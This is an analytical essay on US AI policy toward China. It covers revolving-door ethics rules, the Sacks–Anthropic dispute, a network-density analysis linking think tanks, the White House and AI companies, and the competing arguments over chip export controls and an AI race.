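In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked. They calculated in their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025) that he would have reached the limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft had said that Sacks divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay within the limit. That schedule could have kept him under it, but the ethics office counts any day on which an employee does more than trivial work, paid or not,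 so a long policy call from California could count as a day. The White House kept the count but had not published it.

Kratsios, Michael and Helberg hold full-time posts that need Senate approval. Officials in such posts publish their finances and sign an agreement listing what they will sell and which matters they will avoid. For their first year, they must also normally stay out of matters in which their former employer is a party. These rules are stricter than those for Sacks but have the same gap. During that year, an official from Scale AI ordinarily could not handle a Scale AI contract but could write a national AI strategy that would help Scale AI and its competitors.

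### What officials may do after they leave

The main law on leaving government restricts former officials' contact with their old colleagues much more than it restricts where they may work.

- A permanent ban covers specific matters, such as a contract or a licence application, on which the official worked personally and substantially. The former official may never represent someone else to the government on that matter.
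- A two-year ban covers specific matters that were under the official's responsibility in the last year of service, even if the official did not work on them.
- A one-year cooling-off period stops senior officials from contacting their old department on someone else's behalf to influence a decision. For cabinet secretaries and the most senior White House staff it lasts two years and also covers top officials in other departments.

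The permanent ban does not stop an official who wrote a chip rule from later lobbying on that rule for a company, because writing a rule is a general matter. The one-year ban does cover general rules, but it only bars contact with the official's old department. Congress treats the whole Executive Office of the President as one department for this purpose, so a former National Security Council staff member subject to the one-year ban can't lobby the White House but could lobby BIS the day after leaving.

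Most behind-the-scenes advice is legal from the day an official leaves government. A former official may tell a company which argument will persuade a particular deputy secretary, and may draft a letter for someone else to sign. Driscoll's job as OpenAI describes it, which includes explaining military needs to the company's own teams, is well within these limits even during a cooling-off period.

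Biden's ethics order had extended the one-year ban to two years for his appointees. It also barred senior officials, for a year after they left, from helping others make lobbying contacts that the officials could not make themselves. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day that most of Biden's appointees left office. The one-year ban in the law still applied, and for someone of Chhabra's rank it would normally have ended in January 2026.

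Special government employees are also exempt from the cooling-off period if they worked fewer than 60 days in their last year. Sacks very probably worked at least 60, but the ban still allows him to speak to the president in his other official role as co-chair of the advisory council.

### The two accusations

Sacks's dispute with Anthropic began over regulation. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that in October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". In regulatory capture, established companies use rules to keep competitors out. Krishnan also attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was angry about losing influence and trying to set national policy through California.

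Dario Amodei replied on October 21 with a statement about "inaccurate claims". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on key areas of AI policy and had publicly praised several of Trump's executive orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). He also endorsed Vice President JD Vance's view that AI should bring as much benefit and as little harm as possible. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He disclosed that his venture capital firm had invested in it, so the company's best-known critic and defender were both investors in AI.

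Sacks made the charge about staff on March 1, 2026, two days after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology over a dispute about its military use. He was responding to a 2024 interview in which Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said that Biden officials had planned to control two or three large AI companies and protect them from competition. "True," Sacks wrote, adding, "guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work", and he named Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, reported that the post had received nearly 60 million views.

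Amodei's statement the previous October defended Anthropic's policies but does not address the complaint about whom the company employs. The tracker allows a partial test of that complaint. By August 2026, Anthropic had hired 14 of the more than 100 people on it and OpenAI had hired 22, so Sacks was wrong if he meant that Biden's officials in general went to Anthropic. His case is stronger for the small group who made policy on AI and chips, since Chhabra and Buchanan were among its most important members. Anthropic had also hired more of the people on the tracker than Meta, a much larger company.

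People tend to take jobs with organisations that share their opinions, and Anthropic's support for tight controls made it an obvious employer for people who had written them. Their moves to Anthropic therefore do not prove Sacks's larger claim, that they made policy for the company's benefit while in office. The same reasoning applies to Sacks, who as an investor had argued for light regulation of start-ups and continued to do so in the White House.

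The Revolving Door Project criticizes the investors over financial interests they held while in office. It argues that Trump let the technology industry shape AI policy by making its leaders special government employees and filling the advisory council with investors. By the group's count, 12 of the council's 13 members, including Andreessen, are industry executives or venture capitalists with large investments in AI. The group calls the council a "vessel" that lets such people lobby the president without needing lobbyists, a description Common Dreams also reported.

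The critics of the investors have the stronger argument about financial gain. An official who holds AI investments can gain from a decision on the day it is made, while Chhabra and Buchanan could at most have hoped for jobs that nobody is known to have offered them. But the investors' conflicts are easier to deal with in one respect, because Sacks's sales and waivers left documents that a senator could ask about, whereas an official's private hope of working for a company leaves no such record. Officials must report job talks that create a conflict and stay out of matters that affect the possible employer, but these duties don't apply until the talks begin.

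## How dense is the network when the ties are counted?

Chhabra's career links a think tank, the White House and an AI company, and Matheny's links two think tanks, the White House and the same company. Network analysts measure how closely connected a group of organisations is by its density, the share of all possible ties that exist. The density is 0.53 for six organisations prominent in the debate over chips, but small changes in which organisations and ties are counted can move it to 0.30 or 0.67.

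### From people to organisations

Every tie in a network of careers links a person to an organisation, so there are no direct ties between organisations such as RAND and Anthropic. To connect organisations, analysts convert the network into one of organisations alone, in which two have a tie if at least one person has belonged to both.

*The Duality of Persons and Groups* (Breiger, 1974) gives a method for counting ties. It uses a table A with a row for each person and a column for each organisation, with a 1 where the person belongs to the organisation and a 0 otherwise. Swapping the table's rows and columns gives Aᵀ. The product AᵀA gives the number of people each pair of organisations shares, and AAᵀ gives the number of organisations each pair of people shares.

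Density needs only one more step. Among n organisations there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. If m of those pairs have a tie, then

density = 2m / n(n − 1)

which runs from 0, when no organisations share anyone, to 1, when every pair does.

Converting people's affiliations into ties between organisations loses information, and *Uncovering Places in Two-Mode Networks* (2024) warns that it can also create artificial clusters. Someone who has worked for four organisations creates ties between all six pairs of them, so the four look like a close-knit group even if nobody else has ever moved between any two. The number of ties grows quickly with the number of posts. Mills and Domhoff (2023), in *The Policy-Planning Capacity of the American Corporate Community*, cite a director on ten boards, who creates 45 ties, the same number as 45 directors who each sit on two boards.

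### Five people and six organisations

This example uses Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra, Fontaine and Cuéllar. It counts full-time government posts and any think tank or company role they held at any time since 2019.

| | CSET | RAND | CNAS | Carnegie | White House | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Buchanan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chhabra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
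| Fontaine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cuéllar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Buchanan's entry for Anthropic is the weakest because he was only an adviser there. Removing it would not change the density, because Matheny and Chhabra link the same organisations. Fontaine has a 0 for the White House because he worked at the National Security Council before 2019, and his later seat on the Defense Policy Board was part-time.

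Eight of the 15 possible pairs share at least one person.

| Pair | People who link it | Both roles at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
| CSET and White House | Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra | Arguably |
| CSET and Anthropic | Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra | No known overlap |
| White House and Anthropic | Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra | No known overlap |
| CSET and RAND | Matheny | No known overlap |
| RAND and White House | Matheny | No |
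| RAND and Anthropic | Matheny | Yes, in 2023 |
| CNAS and Anthropic | Fontaine | Yes, since June 2025 |
| Carnegie and Anthropic | Cuéllar | Yes, in the first half of 2026 |

The first pair is arguable because, according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny and Buchanan both had ties to CSET while in government. The seven pairs without a tie all involve CNAS or Carnegie, whose only link in this sample is to Anthropic.

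The six nodes have 8 of 15 possible ties, a density of 0.53. Without Matheny, RAND loses all its ties and the density drops to 5 of 15, or 0.33. Removing Buchanan or Chhabra instead changes nothing, because the other two people at CSET and the White House cover the same pairs. Much of the apparent density therefore comes from one unusually mobile man. Networks of large companies also used to depend on a few such people. Heemskerk et al. (2016) compared the boards of the world's 176 largest corporations at four dates between 1976 and 2013 and found that the ties between countries had come to depend on a growing number of people with a single link each.

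### Adding Krishnan and Kratsios

None of those five people served under Trump after 2019, so the example leaves out the investors and executives who did. Adding Krishnan and Kratsios brings in Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI, each with a tie to the White House. Ten of the 28 possible pairs among the eight organisations now have a tie, so density falls to 0.36. The two added organisations connect to the other five only through the White House.

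However, that bridge depends partly on treating the Biden and Trump White Houses as one organisation. Nobody in the sample worked in both. Chhabra and Krishnan worked there at different times, for presidents who disagreed about AI. If the two administrations count as separate organisations, there are 36 possible pairs, density is 10/36, or 0.28, and the network splits into two groups with no path between them.

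Adding the Horizon Institute, where Matheny and, reportedly, Kratsios have held seats, connects the groups again. If the White House is counted as one of the original eight organisations, adding Horizon creates five more ties and raises density to 15/36, or 0.42. Horizon also provides a second link between Scale AI and Anthropic, which remains even if the White House is split by administration.

### How the choice of people and organisations sets the result

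Anthropic has a tie to every other organisation in the first example. The sampling guarantees this, because all five people entered the sample with an Anthropic role. Any organisation added through them is therefore tied to Anthropic.

Choosing people for their ties to its main rival, OpenAI, puts OpenAI at the centre of the network instead. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board while working at CSET, and Dean Ball went from the White House to the Foundation for American Innovation and then to OpenAI. Together they connect four organisations, and four of the six possible pairs have a tie, for a density of 0.67. A sample of former Nvidia staff would similarly put Nvidia at the centre.

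Breiger met a version of this problem in a study of 18 women in a Southern town and the 14 social events they attended over a year. Of the 153 possible pairs of women, 139 had attended at least one event together, a density of 0.91. With so many ties, Breiger could not see the cliques the study was meant to find. Breiger then dropped the four events that shared at least one guest with every other event. Density among the women fell to 0.30, and two cliques appeared that closely matched those the original researchers had found by hand.

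Anthropic has the same effect here as those four events, because it shares someone with every other organisation. All ten pairs of people have an employer or board in common when Anthropic is included, but only three pairs do when it is removed, a density of 0.30. Those three pairs are among Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra, who form a smaller cluster because they all left CSET for the same White House. Fontaine and Cuéllar then have no ties to the others. The five remaining organisations have three of ten possible ties, so their density is also 0.30.

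Leaving people out can also make the network look less dense than it is. Axios' *Biden's shadow diplomats sweep back to power* (2021) names CNAS and Carnegie among the think tanks that had employed senior Biden officials. None of those officials is in the five-person sample, so it shows no tie between either think tank and the White House. If at least one official from each went to the White House rather than the State Department or another agency, including them would raise the density from 0.53 to 0.67 (10 of 15 possible ties). An earlier starting date would also add the tie between CNAS and the White House, because it would take in Fontaine's time at the National Security Council.

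The rule about full-time posts also excludes the Homeland Security board on which Altman, Amodei and Huang sat together in 2024. Counting such boards would give OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia ties to the government through that one board.

Density changes most when the count includes only known roles that one person held at the same time. Someone who has changed jobs may keep friendships and knowledge from the first employer but no longer owes it a duty. On this count, only two of the 15 pairs had a tie in the first half of 2026, CNAS with Anthropic and Carnegie with Anthropic, for a density of 0.13. By October, after Cuéllar's moves, only Fontaine's tie was left, and density was 0.07.

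Organisations are more likely to replace a lost tie if they wanted it. Mills and Domhoff report that at least 80% of the ties companies have through shared directors serve no strategic purpose. Their main evidence is that companies seldom restore a tie when the director retires or dies. Anthropic did not appoint anyone else from RAND after Matheny left its trust. But it has since chosen two other think tank heads as trustees, so it may have wanted that kind of trustee more than a link with any particular institute.

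### What published studies offer for comparison

The published figures most comparable to the density of 0.53 come from Mills and Domhoff, who studied the 250 largest American corporations and six policy organisations, including the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, in both 1935–36 and 2010–11. They counted two organisations as tied if the two shared a director.

| | 1935–36 | 2010–11 | Six-organisation example |
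|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the connected network | 225 | 226 | 6 |
| Ties | 1,173 | 643 | 8 |
| Density | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.53 |
| Average ties per organisation | 10.4 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

The example is 21 times as dense as the corporate network of 2010–11, yet its average organisation has fewer than half as many ties as the average company there. Most of the difference in density comes from the networks' sizes. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of organisations, but people can hold only so many posts, so large networks are nearly always sparse. The methods also differ. Mills and Domhoff took board seats from directories for a short period and chose companies by size, whereas the example counts almost any role over seven years and includes people chosen for their ties. Mills and Domhoff cite methodological research which found that corporate network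 measures become reliable only with more than 200 companies, far more than the six organisations in the example.

Their results also give a reason not to use density to measure a think tank's position. The whole network became less dense between the two periods, partly because companies and investors came to disapprove of directors with many seats. Brookings nevertheless moved from the middle of the network to first place on two standard measures of centrality. By 2010–11, 16 of its 49 directors sat on the boards of 28 of the largest corporations. Murray and Jordan (2019), in *Sources of Continued Corporate Dominance*, likewise argue that a growing network of policy organisations has made up for the decline in ties between company boards.

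The best comparison for government officials is the work of the political scientists Bastiaan van Apeldoorn and Naná de Graaff. They looked up the careers of the 87 people who had held 30 senior posts in each of the Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama administrations. According to Takase's (2017) review of *American Grand Strategy and Corporate Elite Networks*, 18 of Clinton's officials, 21 of Bush's and 23 of Obama's had held senior corporate posts before taking office. Clinton's officials had links to 48 companies, Bush's to 87 and Obama's to 111, many of them in finance, law and consulting. Thirty-five of the 87 people belonged to the Council on Foreign Relations. Seven of Bush's officials and five of Obama's had links to RAND, and some of Obama's had taken part in CNAS.

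Well over half of the top foreign policy officials in three administrations came to office with business ties, so finding some among the people who make AI policy is not remarkable in itself. These figures are shares of people and can't be compared with a network density. They also depend on the dates chosen. AALEP's *GRAND STRATEGY MAKERS (GSMs) IN THE U.S. PRESIDENCY*, a summary of the same research, gives 25 officials for Clinton and 27 for Bush when it includes corporate jobs held after government.

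Starting from government posts is a much better design than starting from Anthropic, because it could have found no ties. It can also show where the pattern changes. *Trump and the Remaking of American Grand Strategy*, a later book by van Apeldoorn, de Graaff and Jaša Veselinović, found that Trump's first-term team had close ties to business but few to the established policy organisations, including RAND. In a review, Escalera Contreras (2024) points out that the book draws its networks without calculating any measures and does not examine who funds the think tanks. He suggests Biden's cabinet as a subject for later research.

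There appears to be no systematic public map of the people who connect AI companies, think tanks and the offices that set policy on China. Several projects come close. Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduces an interactive map of influence for subscribers that emphasises companies, lobbyists and money. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, which relies on volunteers for its data and is still in testing, is meant to cover everyone from frontier labs to trade unions. Its organisers say that no public resource yet shows where these groups stand on the main questions. The Revolving Door Project's tracker lists moves from one administration to industry, but not the ties among employers.

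Researchers studying AI companies and government have mostly examined how influence operates rather than who is connected to whom. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry might capture regulation. For a study described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, researchers searched news articles for methods of corporate influence and sorted them into 27 patterns. Neither study reports a network density or lists shared staff.

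A proper count would follow van Apeldoorn and de Graaff and choose the government posts first, then record every job that each holder had before and afterwards. The posts might be the commerce secretary, the head of BIS, the departments' members of the End-User Review Committee and the technology staff of the National Security Council. The sample would then include Lutnick and Kessler as well as Chhabra. A search that starts with AI companies and think tanks would probably miss Lutnick and Kessler, who came from finance and trade law.

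## How wide is the range of views on export controls and racing?

People who share an employer or a funder can still disagree, so how closely people are connected tells us little about their opinions. The debate on AI and China often merges the question of how the United States should compete with the question of whether it should race China at all. On the first question, people disagree openly and often fiercely about chip sales. Many academics and China specialists have doubts about racing, but few of the officials and companies with the most power over the rules seem to share them.

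A Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, illustrates both points. The chairman, Republican Tim Scott, said that "sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Members of both parties asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hostile questions about smuggled chips. Yet Huang agreed with Scott on the goal, writing in his testimony that "America must win the global AI competition" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI, and in the same speech accused Huang of risking national security for profit.

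### The case for tight controls

Supporters of tight controls argue that compute is the main American advantage and that the next few years matter most. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, published *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025, just after Trump approved sales of the H200. He argues that China matches or beats the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and lags only in chips. By his figures, the best American AI chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and Nvidia's will be 17 times as powerful by late 2027 if both companies follow their published plans.

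Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips with larger numbers. To test whether this could work, McGuire assumed that it would make two million AI chips in 2026, twice his median estimate. Their combined computing power would still equal only about 4% of Nvidia's output that year, and the share would fall to about 2% in 2027 even if Huawei doubled production again. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest chips that year (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). That later figure falls between McGuire's median case of 500,000 chips of that generation and his high case of a million.

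He was less accurate about how many H200s China would buy. He calculated that three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's licensed sales to China that autumn were $2.4 billion for the quarter, which suggests a far smaller number.

Tarun Chhabra, who helped to write the controls and now works for Anthropic, puts more weight on time. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview from September 2025, he conceded there was "next to no likelihood" of stopping China from making its own chips. In his account, China buys a technology until it can make its own and then pushes out the American supplier, whatever Washington does, so the controls can only protect a lead in the meantime. He thought that period would be decisive because Anthropic expected AI to gain "transformative capabilities" within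 three years. He also assumed that the Chinese military would get whatever China's technology companies developed.

A newer argument concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2, 2026 note from Rhodium Group, a research company that studies China, describes how Anthropic connects this with export controls. The argument is that if AI that builds its successors is dangerous enough to justify slowing down, the United States can safely do so only if China slows down too. Critics can reply that controls also make China less willing to agree to this.

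This camp includes more than Anthropic and former Biden officials. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank better known for defending free markets. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), they argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

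The main objection is that delaying China is worth little if it catches up anyway. Charles Wessner makes this argument in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (CSIS, 2026). He accepts that controls can slow China's progress but denies that they can secure lasting American leadership, and he would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation at home. Chhabra would probably accept most of that. He differs from Wessner mainly in how much he values a few years' delay.

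### The case for selling chips

Supporters of chip sales think denying China chips pushes it to manage without American technology. ITIF's Daniel Castro argues that the uncertainty is as harmful as the restrictions themselves, because no company can plan a billion-dollar business around a chip it may lose at the next policy change. Chinese developers used to write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. More of them now design for Chinese hardware, and each one who switches makes that hardware more useful to the rest. Castro concludes that the controls have delayed China but may leave the United States facing a stronger competitor.

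That argument is also a problem for his own side. If Chinese companies fear sudden changes of policy, a licence that Washington can withdraw will not reassure them, and the on-and-off restrictions on the H20 and H200 may have pushed them towards Huawei just as a ban would have.

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar case in *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*. He expects Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips to build their own and then establish them in the countries that buy Chinese technology. Huang wants the world's AI infrastructure to use American technology, though he also testified that America should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than any other country. Inside the administration, Lutnick and David Sacks have argued for chip sales. The Information Technology Industry Council, which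 represents companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed stronger controls, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Chan does not fully belong to this camp but provides its best evidence. He testified that Chinese suppliers had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. The figures are less striking than they look, because domestic suppliers will gain share in any market that their main competitor can't freely enter. A larger share also does not mean China has as much computing power as it would have had with Nvidia's chips.

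ITIF has also estimated the cost to American companies of losing sales to China. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) calculates that if they stopped selling semiconductors to China entirely, a much more drastic step than any current rule requires, they would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24%. In the paper's mildest case, restrictions on particular Chinese companies cost American firms a tenth of their China revenue, and sales fall by about $8 billion and research spending by about $1 billion.

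The model gives only modest support to Castro's fear of a stronger China. Chinese companies gain about $9 billion of the $77 billion, while South Korean companies gain $21 billion. But Long divides the lost sales in proportion to each country's existing market share, so the model leaves out Castro's main worry, a special effort by Beijing to replace foreign chips.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study that found export controls had no negative effect on American innovation across thirty companies. It also cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use scarce compute more efficiently.

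Supporters of tight controls have a strong reply to the argument about dependence. Chan notes that China set out in 2014, years before the main controls, to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. The controls may have sped up that programme but did not start it. Chhabra adds that American companies have already shown how to escape dependence on Nvidia. Anthropic trains models on Amazon's chips and Google trains them on its own, and no government ordered either company to switch.

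Beijing's reluctance to buy weakens both sides' arguments. McGuire thought China was refusing the weaker H20 as a bargaining move to get better chips, but Beijing then restricted the H200 too. If it keeps restricting purchases, sales will do less to strengthen Chinese AI than McGuire feared and less to keep China dependent than Huang hopes.

### What the dispute turns on

Rhodium Group estimated how looser and tighter export controls would change the compute gap, the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies. In the looser scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the tighter scenario, Washington withdraws the H200 licences and enforces controls on smuggling and remote access. The gap in 2030 also depends on how fast China expands its own chip production.

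| Compute gap | Looser rules | Tighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times |
| 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip production | 5 times | 17 times |
| 2030, strong growth in Chinese chip production | 3 times | 5 times |

Tighter rules give the United States a larger lead in every row. But supporters of chip sales would say that the rows are not independent of the policy, because tighter rules make strong Chinese growth more likely. Rhodium's numbers allow a rough test of this. Let *p* be the chance of strong growth under tighter rules and *q* the chance under looser ones. The average gap expected in 2030 is then

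tighter rules: 17 − 12*p*

looser rules: 5 − 2*q*

If tighter rules made strong growth certain (*p* = 1) and looser rules ruled it out (*q* = 0), the gap would be fivefold under both. With any other values, tighter rules leave a larger gap. On these estimates, even if export controls speed up self-reliance, allowing sales would not preserve a larger compute lead, at least until 2030.

Supporters of sales can still argue that Rhodium's strong-growth case assumes too little growth, or that the harm will come after 2030. They can also argue that revenue and leverage justify accepting a smaller lead. The leverage argument would be more convincing for rented chips than for sold ones, because Washington could order an American cloud provider to cut off a Chinese customer but could not recall an H200 already in Shenzhen.

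The two camps also disagree about which years matter most. If the first country to reach full recursive self-improvement gains a decisive lead, a 12-fold gap in 2027 could matter more than anything that happens in 2030. If AI's effects arrive gradually, a lead that shrinks from 12-fold to fivefold in three years looks like a poor return on the lost sales. Rhodium presents which scenario is right as the fundamental question, and nobody can yet answer it with much confidence. Rhodium expects a muddled policy between the two scenarios.

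Experience since 2022 settles less than either side suggests, because China has had a good deal of American compute throughout. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) bases part of its case on trade statistics, in which China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. This gap arises because the goods pass through other countries, and it includes ordinary servers, so it is better evidence of a hidden route than of the amount smuggled. The paper's estimate of the number of chips also relies on private data.

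Other Chinese companies rented chips legally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. Castro points out that Chinese models kept improving as the controls expanded, but developers may have trained some of those models on chips that the controls were meant to deny them. The models' progress therefore shows what China can do under leaky controls, and may be a poor guide to what it could do under the tighter rules in Rhodium's second scenario.

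### Do China's leaders think they are in a race?

Several China specialists doubt that Beijing is trying to win the same race as Washington. American advocates of racing often treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, as the goal. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that the Communist Party instead asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Transformer adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, does not mention AGI. It also says that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

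Chan likewise told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and public services, and are more concerned with efficiency, adoption and robotics than with AGI. Spending also differs. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

However, the low spending is ambiguous evidence of what China wants. Chan attributes it partly to a shortage of capital and partly to export controls, and even an ambitious company won't spend much on data centres if it can't buy chips. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Official plans are better evidence, though a government might leave out its most sensitive aims. The specialists have a good case against the claim that the US and China are racing towards the same goal, but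 a weaker one against the broader claim that they are rivals in AI.

Chan, for one, does not reject competition. He describes China as "running several different AI races", calls its chip programme "Manhattan Project-like", and titles his recommendations "How America Can Win in AI". He wants to keep export controls but put most of the effort into American AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, goes further and calls the race for a "decisive strategic advantage" (lasting dominance for whoever gets there first) a "dangerous fiction". The danger is that each side will make the story true by acting on it. He and three co-authors studied how technology companies have used the story, and one of them summarised the work for Transformer. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that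 OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Companies have used the same story about China to argue for different policies. Anthropic cites China to support tight export controls, while Nvidia cites it to support selling abroad. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, including in passages on copyright and data centres. A lobbying website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that a Californian safety bill would let China take the lead. Transformer acknowledges that some of the story's advocates are sincere, but companies use the argument for so many purposes that there is reason to check it carefully.

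Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, directly links the idea of an AI race with China to the export controls. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he argues that concern about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into concern about China in particular during 2021 and 2022. American policy then combined support for companies pursuing AGI with efforts to slow China down. Triolo opposes both the race and the controls. Like Castro, he thinks restricting chips has high costs, but Castro still wants the United States to win the race.

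### Cooperation, agreed limits and a halt

Advocates of cooperation often grant that the US and China are rivals. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in a commentary that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest over powerful military technology becomes. In its view, the balance of power survives if both countries obtain transformative AI at about the same time, while racing exposes each to an extreme risk of losing. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from a close contest and wants tighter export controls to make it less close.

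Babic and Wong (2026) call the "AI race" a misnomer and compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. Going for the stag is then the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to do the same. Likewise, two countries that would both gain from limits on AI may still race if neither is confident that the other will keep to an agreement.

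The United States and China have some basis for trust. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes, and scientists from the two countries meet regularly to discuss AI risks. China has been American researchers' largest source of foreign collaborators since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Most American work on AI safety, however, has no foreign co-authors. None of this would let either government check what the other is training, as a binding limit would require.

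Supporters of an AI halt have reasons both to favour and to oppose export controls. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a research agenda that favours preparing for an internationally coordinated halt to the most advanced AI development. It lists possible drawbacks of controls, including antagonising China and alienating allies. It also notes that if China had its own chip industry, any future safeguards built into American chips would not reach it. People who want to stop the race may therefore share Nvidia's interest in keeping China on American hardware, though their reason would be to keep China within reach of those safeguards.

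Warren combines the views differently, wanting both slower AI development and fewer chips for China. People can therefore combine opinions on the two questions in any of four ways.

| | Wants the United States to win the race | Questions the race or wants to slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Tight controls | McGuire, Scissors and Wong, Scott | Warren |
| More chip sales or fewer controls | Huang, Castro, David Sacks | Triolo |

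Anthropic is hard to place in this range because it wants to preserve an American lead and, if Rhodium describes its argument correctly, to use some of that lead to develop AI more slowly.

### Disagreement within institutions and among grantees

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks specialists both questions, so the best available test is whether people with the same employer or funder disagree. They plainly disagree about how to compete. CSIS has published both Wessner's sceptical report and *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which argues that export controls are really about AI and that critics who focus on semiconductors miss the stakes. CNAS, whose head is an Anthropic trustee, has published work on stopping chip smuggling. Its website also carries a 2024 commentary, *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race*, which questions whether the controls have held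 China back. The CNAS commentary and Wessner's report differ on chips, but both treat American leadership as the goal.

Carnegie has allowed more debate on the second question. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, an older commentary that Carnegie lists among its work, Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang argued for both competition and cooperation. More recently, Sheehan and Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, wrote that officials often ask whether the United States or China is winning the AI race. They answered that AI is winning and that neither country is ready for it. Cuéllar now manages Anthropic's relations with governments, so the company that critics most often accuse of promoting the racing story employs someone who has questioned it.

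Coefficient Giving's grantees also differ, and the foundation does not seem to want a single line on China from them. It is the main funder of Transformer, which published an article naming the foundation and two of its other grantees, RAND and CSET, among those who appear to have shaped Biden's policy of containing China. The foundation also supports the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. Transformer disclosed both ties in the article.

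RAND's staff and collaborators do not all agree either. Amodei credited a RAND draft for his "entente strategy", in which democracies would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals chips. Chan, who was lead author on a 2025 RAND paper about Chinese AI policy, thinks controls are only a partial solution.

These examples show that disagreement exists, but not how common it is. A think tank might publish one sceptical commentary for every ten in favour of controls, and only a full count of its publications would show that.

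### Who gets a hearing?

Doubts about racing are rarer among people in power. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a podcast, opens with two cabinet secretaries. Scott Bessent wants to make sure the United States keeps its lead, and Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, says that it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Congressional committees frame the issue similarly. The Senate called Huang's hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage", and the House called Chan's "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Two hearings are a small sample, but a witness who wanted to question the race would have had to dispute the premise of the hearing's title.

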